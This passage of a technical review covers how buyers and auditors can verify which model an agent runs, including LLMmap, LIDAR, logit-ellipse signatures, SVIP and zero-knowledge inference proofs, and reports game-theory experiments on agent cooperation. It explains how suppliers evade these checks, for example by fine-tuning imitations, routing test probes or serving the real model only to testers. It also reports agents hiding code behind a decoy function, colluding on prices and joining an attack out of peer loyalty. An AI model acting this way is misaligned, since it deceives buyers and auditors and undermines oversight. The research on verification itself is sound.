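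Knowing the classifier matters less. Adding answers selected with a copy of the test raised the pass rate on the style test by four to seven percentage points, so a tester would gain little by hiding only the classifier.

Imitating a model from another family made LLMmap harder to pass but the style test easier. When the small Gemma imitated the large Qwen2, it never passed LLMmap but passed the style test 95% of the time. The style test's classifier had to separate only these two models, so it may have relied on a few obvious differences that were easy to copy.

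The supplier may not need to train anything. Zhang and colleagues also tried showing the small models five of the large model's answers before each question. With these examples, Qwen2 passed the style test 64% of the time and Phi-3 passed 71% of the time, which was better than Phi-3 did with GhostPrint. The method failed completely against LLMmap for both model families.

The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the computing power to try bigger ones. The experiments therefore don't show whether a cheap model could imitate a leading commercial one, since the gap in ability may be wider than between the models tested.

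### Identifying the model inside a coding agent

The tests so far assume that a model receives a question and returns an answer. In an agent, a program called a harness sits between the user and the model. It gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls, and feeds the results back. Wang and colleagues, who warned that a text watermark may disappear when an agent acts, tried to identify the model from the agent's actions. Their method, LIDAR, is for developers who run a coding agent on their own computer while a remote company supplies the model. These developers can see every file the agent opens and every command it runs, but not which model the company is serving.

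LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In the first task, the agent must fix a function that mishandles blank text, and only the second version includes an instruction to run the tests before finishing. In the second task, one version makes the first test run fail with a temporary error, so the developer can see whether the agent retries or looks for the cause. In the third task, one version includes an outdated test that contradicts the written instructions.

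Different models can produce the same correct code in different ways. In one run of the blank-text task, DeepSeek's V4-Pro inspected the file, changed it and reported back. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 also reread the file after changing it. MiniMax M3 looked at where else the program used the function and ran the tests. LIDAR converts the six runs into 272 measurements, such as how often the agent tests its work after the last change, and finds the model whose earlier runs were most similar.

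Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses. LIDAR identified the right model 91%, 99% and 96% of the time. In the same harnesses, LLMmap was right 45% to 57% of the time, and a version of Model Equality Testing adapted to name models was right 67% to 81% of the time. LIDAR needed 15 sets of six runs from each model as a reference, and a separate reference for each harness. When the true model might be missing from the reference data, LIDAR's accuracy fell to 71% to 76% for models in the data, and it misidentified 12% to 15% of the other models as ones in the data.

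The researchers also tried two simple disguises on six of the models. The first was a system instruction to hide the model's identity. LIDAR's accuracy stayed at 100% in one harness and fell from 97% to 92% in another. The second was software that added a notice to the final reply and removed model names from it. LIDAR's accuracy didn't change, because the agent's actions stayed the same. The accuracy of Model Equality Testing fell from 83% to 17% in one harness, probably because the test compares characters by position and a sentence added at the start shifts every later character.

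LIDAR doesn't test a supplier who fine-tunes a model to copy another model's working habits, the way GhostPrint copies another model's answers. Such a supplier would have to imitate many habits at once, since it took at least 25 groups of related measurements to account for 80% of the evidence in a typical case. But LIDAR always uses the same six tasks, and a supplier who knew them could train on just those. LIDAR also wouldn't help someone buying a laptop, because the merchant's agent runs in an unknown harness on the merchant's computer.

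### Recognising an agent from conversation

The buyer can at least talk to the merchant's agent. White and colleagues had a "detective" agent talk with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts. The conversations were ordinary ones, mostly about customer service and negotiation. After a few exchanges, a simple classifier that used word choice, letter sequences and punctuation named the right model 98% of the time. It told two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS apart 95% of the time.

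Identifying the system prompt was harder. Given two possible prompts, classifiers picked the right one 91% of the time on average, but less than 80% of the time when one paraphrased the other. They needed roughly 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which a tester can't collect for every merchant.

White and colleagues therefore trained a second program to judge whether two conversations were with the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. It needs no training examples from the agents it compares. Given one pair of conversations with the same agent and another with two agents that differed only in their system prompts, it rated the same-agent pair as more alike 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With 50 conversations per agent, the figure rose to 94%. Model Equality Testing reached 60% on single pairs, though it wasn't designed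 for these conditions.

When another model paraphrased every reply, the program's score on single pairs fell by 10 percentage points, but with ten pairs it was back at 94%. Removing punctuation or changing the randomness of the replies lowered the score by less than three points, whereas cutting a conversation from three exchanges to one lowered it by almost 20. The program scored 87% on the chatbots of five real airlines, after the researchers removed airline names and the opening exchange and changed the flight details. It scored 81% on conversations with suspected scammers on social media, with repeated messages removed.

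This kind of matching could help catch swindlers who start again under a new name, since they may keep the same agent. But a shop or a buyer would get many false matches. At the threshold White and colleagues chose for 50 conversations per agent, the program recognised the same agent 76% of the time and wrongly matched different agents 7% of the time. If a buyer compared an honest new seller with 100 known swindlers, the seller would match about seven of them. With only one conversation per agent, the rates were 37% and about 10%. The program also couldn't tell an honest merchant from a swindler who used the same ready-made agent and prompt.

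### Secret questions and new kinds of question

A supplier can cheat on a fixed set of probes without fine-tuning a model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to recognise LLMmap's probes and send them to the strong model, while the weak model answered everything else. The service then passed LLMmap 35% of the time for Gemma and 70% for the other two families. An operator can also hide its model by intercepting answers that might reveal it. When an answer named the model or refused a request, Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with an answer from a random model, which cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half.

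A tester can avoid both tricks by asking questions that look like any other customer's. Pasquini and colleagues drew 30 questions at random from a public collection of 52,000 everyday tasks, such as summarising a paragraph or finding a synonym. LLMmap still reached about 90% accuracy with these questions. The tester could draw a new set for every check and keep it secret beforehand, but would have to retrain the classifier each time on every candidate model's answers to it.

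Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, and secret questions can serve as one, but they protect less well than a cryptographic key. Knowing a thousand other keys doesn't help anyone guess the one in use, whereas questions of one kind resemble each other, and GhostPrint exploits that resemblance. Zhang and colleagues trained the imitation on 80% of their questions and tested it on the rest, so the pass rates in the table are for questions it had never seen. To catch a fine-tuned imitation, a tester has to ask a new kind of question or a much wider range of questions.

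The supplier can also adapt to new kinds of test. It trains one adapter for each test, plus a router, a small component that decides how much each adapter contributes to an answer. Zhang and colleagues call this the continual setting. With all three adapters installed, the small models passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time, the style test 51% to 58%, and the ten-answer version of Model Equality Testing 17% to 53%. One service could therefore defend itself against several tests at once, with some loss on most of them.

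The same experiment also measured how the small models did on tests the supplier hadn't yet trained them to pass. With adapters for the other two tests but none for LLMmap, Gemma and Qwen2 each passed LLMmap 20% of the time, and Phi-3 never did. Adapters for other tests didn't help Qwen2 or Phi-3 pass Model Equality Testing. They passed it 23% and 43% of the time with those adapters, compared with 33% and 43% with no adapters. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless believe, based on the 23% and 43% pass rates, that some of the training carries over to unfamiliar tests.

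A tester who introduces a new kind of question therefore has an advantage until the supplier notices it, collects the strong model's answers and trains another adapter. That takes little time or money, so the tester would have to keep inventing new kinds of question, and would also have to hide who is asking them. A supplier that knows which account belongs to a testing organisation can serve the genuine model to that account and the cheap one to everyone else, so no question from that account would expose the substitution.

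## Signatures in a model's probabilities, and proofs of inference

One model can learn to write like another, but it can't easily copy the other's probabilities. Some vendors let customers see these probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary at each step. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) showed that they always fit a geometric shape peculiar to the model. The shape comes from the way nearly all current models are built, so the vendor doesn't have to add anything. The check needs only the probabilities from one step, whereas a watermark test needs a hundred tokens or more.

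### Why the outputs lie on an ellipse

A typical model ends with two steps. Normalisation treats the numbers from the earlier layers as the coordinates of a point and moves that point to a fixed distance from the origin. A linear layer then multiplies the new coordinates by a table of weights to produce one logit per token.

Suppose a model works with only two coordinates, and the earlier layers produce 3 and 4. That point is 5 units from the origin. Normalisation divides both coordinates by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8), which is 1 unit from the origin. Whatever the earlier layers produce, the result lies on a circle of radius 1. (Real models use a larger radius, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the linear layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the point moves to (1.8, 0.8) and the circle becomes an ellipse. Every output (*x*, *y*) of this model satisfies

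$$\left(\frac{x}{3}\right)^2 + y^2 = 1.$$

A real linear layer also rotates the shape and produces many more numbers than it receives. If the toy model had a vocabulary of three tokens, each output would be a point in three-dimensional space, and the ellipse would lie on a tilted plane. The number of coordinates before the linear layer is the model's hidden size, *d*. The same reasoning applies to Llama 3 70B, which has a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its ellipse has thousands of dimensions.

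Vendors usually reveal the logarithms of the probabilities rather than the logits. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a number that is the same for every token. A checker can cancel that number by subtracting the average log-probability from each one, and the results still lie on an ellipse.

### Checking an output

To check an output, someone who knows the final layers' weights reverses the linear layer and measures how far the result is from the origin. In the toy model, the checker divides the first coordinate of (1.8, 0.8) by 3 and gets back (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of exactly 1. If another model doubles the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 1.5, the same point becomes (1.2, 1.2). The checker again divides the first coordinate by 3 and gets (0.4, 1.2), at a distance of about 1.26, so this output came from a different model. The two ellipses cross, but with thousands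 of dimensions an output will almost never fall on a crossing.

Finlayson's group and two other researchers, Yang and Wu, showed in 2024 that the flat sheet is also a signature. This linear signature is easy to forge. A forger can work out where the sheet lies from about *d* outputs, or roughly 4,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and then adjust the probabilities of any other model until they lie on the sheet.

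Finlayson and colleagues tested the ellipse signature on four open models, Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. The models have different vocabularies, so the researchers moved each model's outputs onto the other models' sheets, keeping the probabilities of shared tokens as close as possible to the originals. Every output then had the linear signature of whichever model it was compared with. But its distance was close to 1 only for the model that had produced it, and the error for the other models was several orders of magnitude larger. The ellipse signature also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint, a copy saved near the end of training.

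### What forging would cost

A forger without the weights could try to work out the ellipse from the vendor's answers. The equation of a general ellipse has

$$\frac{d(d+3)}{2}$$

unknown coefficients, and each output helps to determine one of them. Five outputs are enough for the toy model, but a hidden size of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million.

The number of outputs therefore grows as *d*². Vendors reveal only a few log-probabilities per query, and the forger needs about *d* of them for each output, which raises the number of queries to *d*³. The forger also runs out of short prompts and has to use longer ones, which adds a factor of log *d*. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the total cost at OpenAI's prices in September 2025:

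| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | at most 4,650 (estimated) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Llama's weights are public, so the last row represents a closed model of the same size. By comparison, the answers needed to spoof a green-list watermark cost $42.

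The forger must then fit an ellipse to the outputs by solving about *d*² equations with *d*² unknowns. The time grows with the cube of the number of equations, or *d*⁶, so doubling the hidden size multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting on 64 processors for up to 256 dimensions. Going from 256 to 8,192 would multiply the time by about a billion, and they estimate that fitting the ellipse for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They warn that this extrapolation is rough. Graphics processors can't speed up the fitting for large models because the data takes up too much memory, and approximate methods gave badly wrong ellipses.

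The attack does work on small models. The researchers accurately recovered the ellipse of one with a million parameters and a hidden size of 64.

### Limits of the ellipse signature

Nobody has proved that a forger must fit the ellipse first. Finlayson and colleagues know of no other way to produce new points on it, but they claim only that the signature resists forgery. Even if no other way exists, the protection is weaker than cryptography. Adding one bit to a good cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it, while a vendor would have to make its model much larger to double a forger's work.

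Anyone who has the final layers' weights can immediately forge the signature by choosing a point at the right distance from the origin and passing it through the linear layer. The signature therefore doesn't protect open models. Anyone who can check the signature can also forge it, as with the message authentication codes in LoRo-Mark. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring vendors to give their ellipses to a trusted third party, which could check the log-probabilities if a user sued over a harmful answer and the vendor denied producing it. A buying agent dealing with a merchant for the first time would also have to send its evidence to that third party.

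The log-probabilities needed as evidence would often be unavailable. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was the only major vendor that gave access to them, for a few models and only through workarounds. A merchant's agent normally sends only text.

A forger can also reuse genuine outputs. The signature covers each token's probabilities separately, so someone who has saved many outputs can reorder them so that the most likely tokens spell out a message the model never wrote. To detect this, the vendor could keep a record of every output, or use a program to reconstruct the preceding text from the probabilities and look for mismatches.

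Finally, the check covers only the last layers. Vendors sometimes quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save money. Finlayson and colleagues expect the signature to survive this because vendors rarely quantise the last layer. If it does, the signature can still trace an answer to a model, but a customer who paid for full precision wouldn't detect the cheaper version. The check would probably also miss a merchant's fine-tuning of the earlier layers to make the model more willing to mislead customers.

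### A secret test of the model's internal state

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that uses data from further inside the model. The test is for customers who rent computing power from small, unfamiliar providers, which may secretly substitute a smaller model. Unlike the ellipse signature, it is designed for open models.

The provider has to return its answer with about 4 kilobytes of numbers computed from the model's hidden states, which are the numbers in the last layer as the model reads the prompt. The customer feeds the returned numbers into a small network to get a prediction, and separately computes the correct result from the prompt and a secret. The prediction and the correct result should be close only if the hidden states came from the right model. The platform that connects customers and providers trains all the small networks beforehand and gives the provider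 only an encoded form of the secret. Without a secret, a provider could compute the correct result itself and search for numbers that lead to it, which worked 99.9% of the time.

Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. It rejected between 3% and 4.4% of honest responses and accepted fewer than 3% of responses from smaller models. If the errors are independent, 30 queries reduce both error rates to below 1 in 100,000. For Llama 2 13B, SVIP added 0.0017 seconds per query for the provider and 0.0056 seconds for the customer.

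The platform has to issue a new secret after about 400 to 600 queries, because a provider that has collected a few hundred honest responses under one secret can train an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states pass the check. A provider can also pose as a customer, collect secrets together with their encoded forms, and learn to decode others. With 200,000 pairs, this attack recovered between 12% and 40% of new secrets, depending on the model. Sun and colleagues suggest retraining the networks at that point, which takes less than an hour and a half on one graphics processor. That seems too late, because the provider could by then cheat up to 40% of customers.

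SVIP's calculation uses the prompt but not the answer. A provider could therefore run the large model on the prompt to return the correct numbers, but use a small model to write the reply. A customer who catches a provider cheating can't convince others, because anyone who knows the secret can invent numbers that pass or fail.

### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference requires no shared secret. The vendor first publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof, and *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) explains that the checker learns nothing else about the weights. The vendor still sees the prompt.

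Such a proof would usefully supplement a model card, the developer's description of a model. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. If an auditor published test results for a model next to the commitment, a buyer could connect a merchant's offer to the audited model. Unlike hardware attestation, this would not require trusting a chip maker.

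Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe the main techniques in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. Repeating these sums would take the checker too much computation, so it uses a procedure called sumcheck. The vendor first claims a total. In each round, a random number from the checker and a short formula from the vendor reduce the claim to one about a sum half as long, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. If the vendor lied about the total, it has to defend a false claim in every round, and the random numbers almost certainly expose the lie. In practice, the vendor derives the random numbers from a hash of the proof so far, so it can finish the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

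Some steps, such as turning logits into probabilities, aren't sums. For these, the vendor uses a table of all valid inputs and outputs and proves that every pair in its calculation is in it. zkLLM, published in 2024, combined sumcheck with these tables and a special method for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls it a milestone because it extended these proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. But a single proof took 803 seconds to make and 3.95 seconds to check.

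Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system from MoonMath.ai and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. The table gives each developer's own figures for a single graphics processor, though zkLLM ran on an older processor than the others.

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
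| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion) | 111 | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 44 | 141 MB | No |

Xia and colleagues also list a claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but it comes from a vendor's blog post that was not peer-reviewed.

Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. For a request of 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. That is too slow for ordinary conversation, but 6.4 cents is little to pay for assurance about a $1,000 laptop order. Proving a shorter offer might not be much faster. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for two small GPT-2 models took only about 1.8 times as long when the text grew from 4 tokens to 32.

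Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, so Sable isn't a zero-knowledge system. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, which makes Sable suitable only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights but, by Solberg's account, proves less about the reply. By default it checks a single token, and a truncated reply passes as a complete one. A merchant could therefore send "We deliver by Friday" and leave out "if the warehouse has stock". Sable covers every token, the random choices between tokens, and the point at which the model stops.

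Both systems prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the rounding can differ between machines, so the same calculation doesn't always give the same result. The vendor has to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and that version behaves slightly differently from the original. For Qwen2.5, its top-ranked token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. An auditor would therefore have to test the version that the vendor serves.

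*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking the ordinary model. The vendor commits to a record of its calculation, and the proof covers randomly chosen pieces of it, with an allowance for rounding. If half the pieces are wrong, 105 random checks will miss them all about once in 10³¹ attempts. The method is at an early stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

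Random checks are good at catching a vendor that runs a cheaper model throughout, but they allow smaller changes. With Song's default settings, a vendor can skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in a reply. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work and still lets the vendor replace 19 tokens of a 200-token offer, when changing one can be enough to mislead a buyer.

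## Whether recognising a partner makes language-model agents cooperate

Even if nobody could fake these markers, and a buying agent always knew exactly which program or model it was dealing with, it would still need a reason to expect the seller to deliver the laptop. Game theory provides such a reason for short programs that can read each other's code. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments and is much less clear.

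### Programs that cooperate with their copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each instead of 2. Similarly, in a laptop sale, the buyer would do best by taking the laptop without paying, and the merchant by taking the money and keeping the laptop.

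In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2 points. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching alone, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. (The rule itself is older. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* traces it back to a paper from 1984.)

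The program's text both identifies the agent and contains the instruction to cooperate, much as the yeast protein both acts as the label and provides the help. A cheat who copies the text exactly therefore also copies that instruction.

This argument works only if each player runs the program they show. A merchant who shows the matching program but runs one that always defects gets 3 points instead of 2. Attestation could meet that condition as long as the chip's keys are safe and the attested program also controls the payment or the delivery.

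Even perfect transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that an equilibrium of the ordinary game remains one when players submit programs that ignore what they read. Two programs that always defect are therefore also a program equilibrium. If the merchant's program always defects, the buyer can only lose by cooperating. Submitting the cooperative program makes sense for either side only if both expect it.

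### Cooperating with programs that aren't identical

Exact matching is brittle. As the 2016 paper points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, although comments don't change what a program does. Two companies that implemented the same rule independently would almost certainly write different code, so their agents would never cooperate. A buyer and a merchant would also need to run the same program, with instructions for both roles.

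A program could instead accept others that are similar enough to itself. An extra comment in the code would then not cause a rejection, but a cheat could copy the program, change "cooperate" to "defect" in one place, and still be accepted because the two programs are almost identical. Similarity is therefore useful only if it is based on what the programs do.

A stricter approach is to cooperate only after finding a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses Löb's theorem, a result in the logic of provability, to show that two such programs can cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P.

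If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. The proof system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, so the programs find that proof and cooperate. This works even if they have no lines of code in common. The 2016 paper extends the idea to programs that can search for only a limited time.

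Two programs that each run the other and copy its choice would run each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) sets such cases aside by assuming that every program either stops or receives a default move, such as defection.

Nobody can prove such things about a language model, but the model can write a short program and let the program play.

### When language models write the programs

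In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand such programs. They collected 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds and asked 12 models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had no comments or revealing class names, and 84% of the time when random strings had replaced nearly every name. The models did worse on programs that make random choices.

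Agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten rounds, and each program received the other's code. After a match, the agents could study the opponent's code and past moves and write a new program for the next one. Each pairing played ten runs of ten matches. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively and without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

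The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents, and agents of every type generally scored best against cooperative ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on versions of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. Once the agents had a record of each other's behaviour, which a buyer meeting a merchant for the first time lacks, they mostly relied on that.

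Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to calculate which type of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, agents that only maximised their score displaced both other types.

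In the coin game, a deceptive agent also tried to mislead readers of its code. It planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move, and told the programmer to hide this behind a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move". The finished program did not include the decoy, but such a trick could fool a buyer who judges published code by its names and comments.

In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that were meant to recognise similar code and cooperate with it. It wrote the two programs in each pair independently, so they weren't identical. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

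That is far better than exact matching could achieve, but recognition may not explain the result. The instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat if the code analysis was inconclusive, and two tit-for-tat programs cooperate without recognising each other. The test also didn't include a program that imitated a cooperative one in order to cheat.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

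In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested recognition without any code. Their models played a public goods game, in which each of two players receives 10 points a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players split it equally. For each point contributed, the contributor loses 0.2 points and the partner gains 0.8. If both contribute everything, each finishes the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes.

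In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o played Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Each model's prompt described its partner either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the same model. It also contained an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, or neither. The models played 100 games of 20 rounds under each partner description for each of the nine combinations of instructions.

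The second experiment repeated the first with reworded prompts, without the per-round reminders of the rules and the partner's name, and without requests for the models' reasoning. The table shows how many more or fewer points a model contributed per round when it was told its partner was a copy of itself, averaged over the partner's three possible instructions.

| Model | First experiment, collective | First experiment, selfish | Second experiment, collective | Second experiment, selfish |
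|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +3.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the first experiment, the claim made three of the four models more generous when their instructions were selfish and less generous when their instructions were collective. The largest change for any single combination was 4.2 points. (One sentence in the paper has the selfish models giving less, but the paper's table and conclusion agree that they gave more.)

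Llama 4, the apparent exception, was probably responding to Qwen3's changed behaviour rather than to the name. It gave 2.0 to 2.6 points more when Qwen3 was told to be selfish and 1.1 to 1.9 points less when Qwen3 was told to be collective. Unlike the other models, it also showed no large difference in the first round, before it had seen any results.

Long and Teplica don't know why the direction of the effect depended on the instructions. Models sometimes wrote that the partner had similar reasoning abilities, and Long and Teplica suggest that models with collective instructions may have been wary of defection. Another possible explanation is that a model can't infer its partner's instructions from the partner's name. A model told to be generous might then expect less generosity from a copy without those instructions, while a selfish model might expect a copy to be nicer than a stranger.

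The reminders may also have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 occasionally commented on them in its reasoning, in one case counting "the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". Long and Teplica suspect that the repetition made models more cautious. In the second experiment, the largest change fell to 1.3 points, and the extra generosity of the selfish models almost disappeared. Long and Teplica describe the effect there as slightly less pronounced, which understates the difference.

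In the third experiment, the claim was true because four copies of the same model played together, all with the same instructions, for 50 games under each condition. Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions gave up to 2.5 points more when told that its partners were copies, whereas the same information had made it give less in the earlier experiments. Qwen3 with selfish instructions also gave up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 with selfish instructions gave less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The number of players and the mix of instructions had also changed, so the truth of the claim doesn't necessarily explain the new results.

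The models read a sentence about their partner's identity that they had no way to check, and in two of the three experiments that sentence was false. A merchant's agent can just as easily tell a buying agent, falsely, that it runs on the same model. A verified marker would let the buying agent detect the false claim, but these experiments give no reason to think that a true and verified claim would reliably make the merchant's agent more cooperative.

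### How well a model's name predicts its behaviour

A name could still be useful if models differ enough in their general willingness to cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, a number given in the prompt. In the ten cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

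Those two figures aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine models that played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and its figure comes from just 72 games. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that also played each other. Cooperation still varied widely within each group, where the comparison is fair. It ranged from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5% among the nine, and from 1.5% to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash among the 16.

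However, a marker would have to identify the exact model version. OpenAI's Mini models cooperated 50% of the time in version 4o, 39% in version 4.1 and 6% in version 5. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8% in version 2.0 to 29% in version 2.5 and 57% in version 3. Rates also changed between smaller updates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36%, while GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%. According to Affonso, a buyer could not have predicted these changes from the vendors' announcements.

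Affonso calls the vendor the best predictor of cooperation. This is true mainly of Anthropic, whose four larger models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, so a buyer who knows only that a merchant's agent runs on an OpenAI model can predict very little about whether it will cooperate.

An average cooperation rate can also hide what happens in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. That round matters most to a buyer because it most resembles a single purchase from a merchant the buyer will never meet again. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth and last. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 61% to 32%. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

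For many models, the partner's behaviour mattered more than anything they could learn from its name. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected, so its overall rate would have been much lower against opponents that defected more often. GPT-5 Nano hardly responded to its partner's behaviour, cooperating 2% of the time after cooperation and 1% after defection.

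Most of the 16 models that played each other cooperated with their own copies about as much as with other models, or more. The prompt described the partner only as "another player", so this need not mean that the models recognised their copies. Two copies of a model that rewards cooperation will do well together even if neither recognises the other.

### What the operator's instructions can change

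Affonso gave the models no system prompt. He planned to vary their goals and personalities but didn't do so at scale. A merchant's agent has a system prompt that the merchant writes. The differences in the public goods games show how much a single line of instructions can matter, and Kimi K2 wrote mostly defensive or mostly exploitative programs depending on its instructions.

Models may also follow instructions to cheat. Affonso cites a 2025 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with requests to be dishonest 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for people. So even if a marker proves that a merchant uses a cooperative model, that model may not cooperate under the merchant's instructions.

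It would be more useful to identify and test the model and its system prompt together. Affonso's study cost $1,950, or about 4 cents a game, so an auditor could afford to repeat the games for every new version and every change of prompt. But the models were playing for points, and Affonso notes that nobody has established whether they would behave the same way in natural negotiations with real money.

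### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Two agents that recognise each other can also cooperate against a third party. Suppose two merchants sell the same laptop, which costs them $950, and share a market of two buyers a day. If both charge $1,150, each sells one laptop and earns $200. If one cuts the price to $1,100, that merchant sells two laptops and earns $300, while the other earns nothing. If both charge $1,100, each earns $150. The merchants are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the buyers benefit when a merchant defects by cutting the price.

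Tennenholtz's rule lets two competing merchants keep their prices high. Each merchant publishes a program that charges $1,150 if the rival's program is identical and $1,100 otherwise. A merchant who switches to any other program earns at most $150, so both keep the higher price and every buyer pays $50 more. Members of an ordinary cartel discover cheating only after losing sales, whereas these programs would detect it before setting a price, and better attestation would make the cartel more reliable.

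A competition authority that could read the programs would at least find the rule in them, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner count this kind of auditing among the advantages of open code. Language models that set prices directly would leave no such rule. They may also collude without an agreement. Affonso cites simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which simpler learning programs reached collusive prices without instructions to collude.

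The third party could also be an agent's own user. In the first public goods experiment, three models instructed to maximise their own payoff gave an average of 2 to 3 points more per round when told the partner was a copy. This may have been sensible in that game, because generosity can encourage a partner to give more later. Long and Teplica didn't test bargaining, but a buying agent with the same tendency might accept a higher price from a merchant's agent that claims to be the same model.

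There is some evidence of such loyalty outside games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the attack on Hugging Face, found that agents joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

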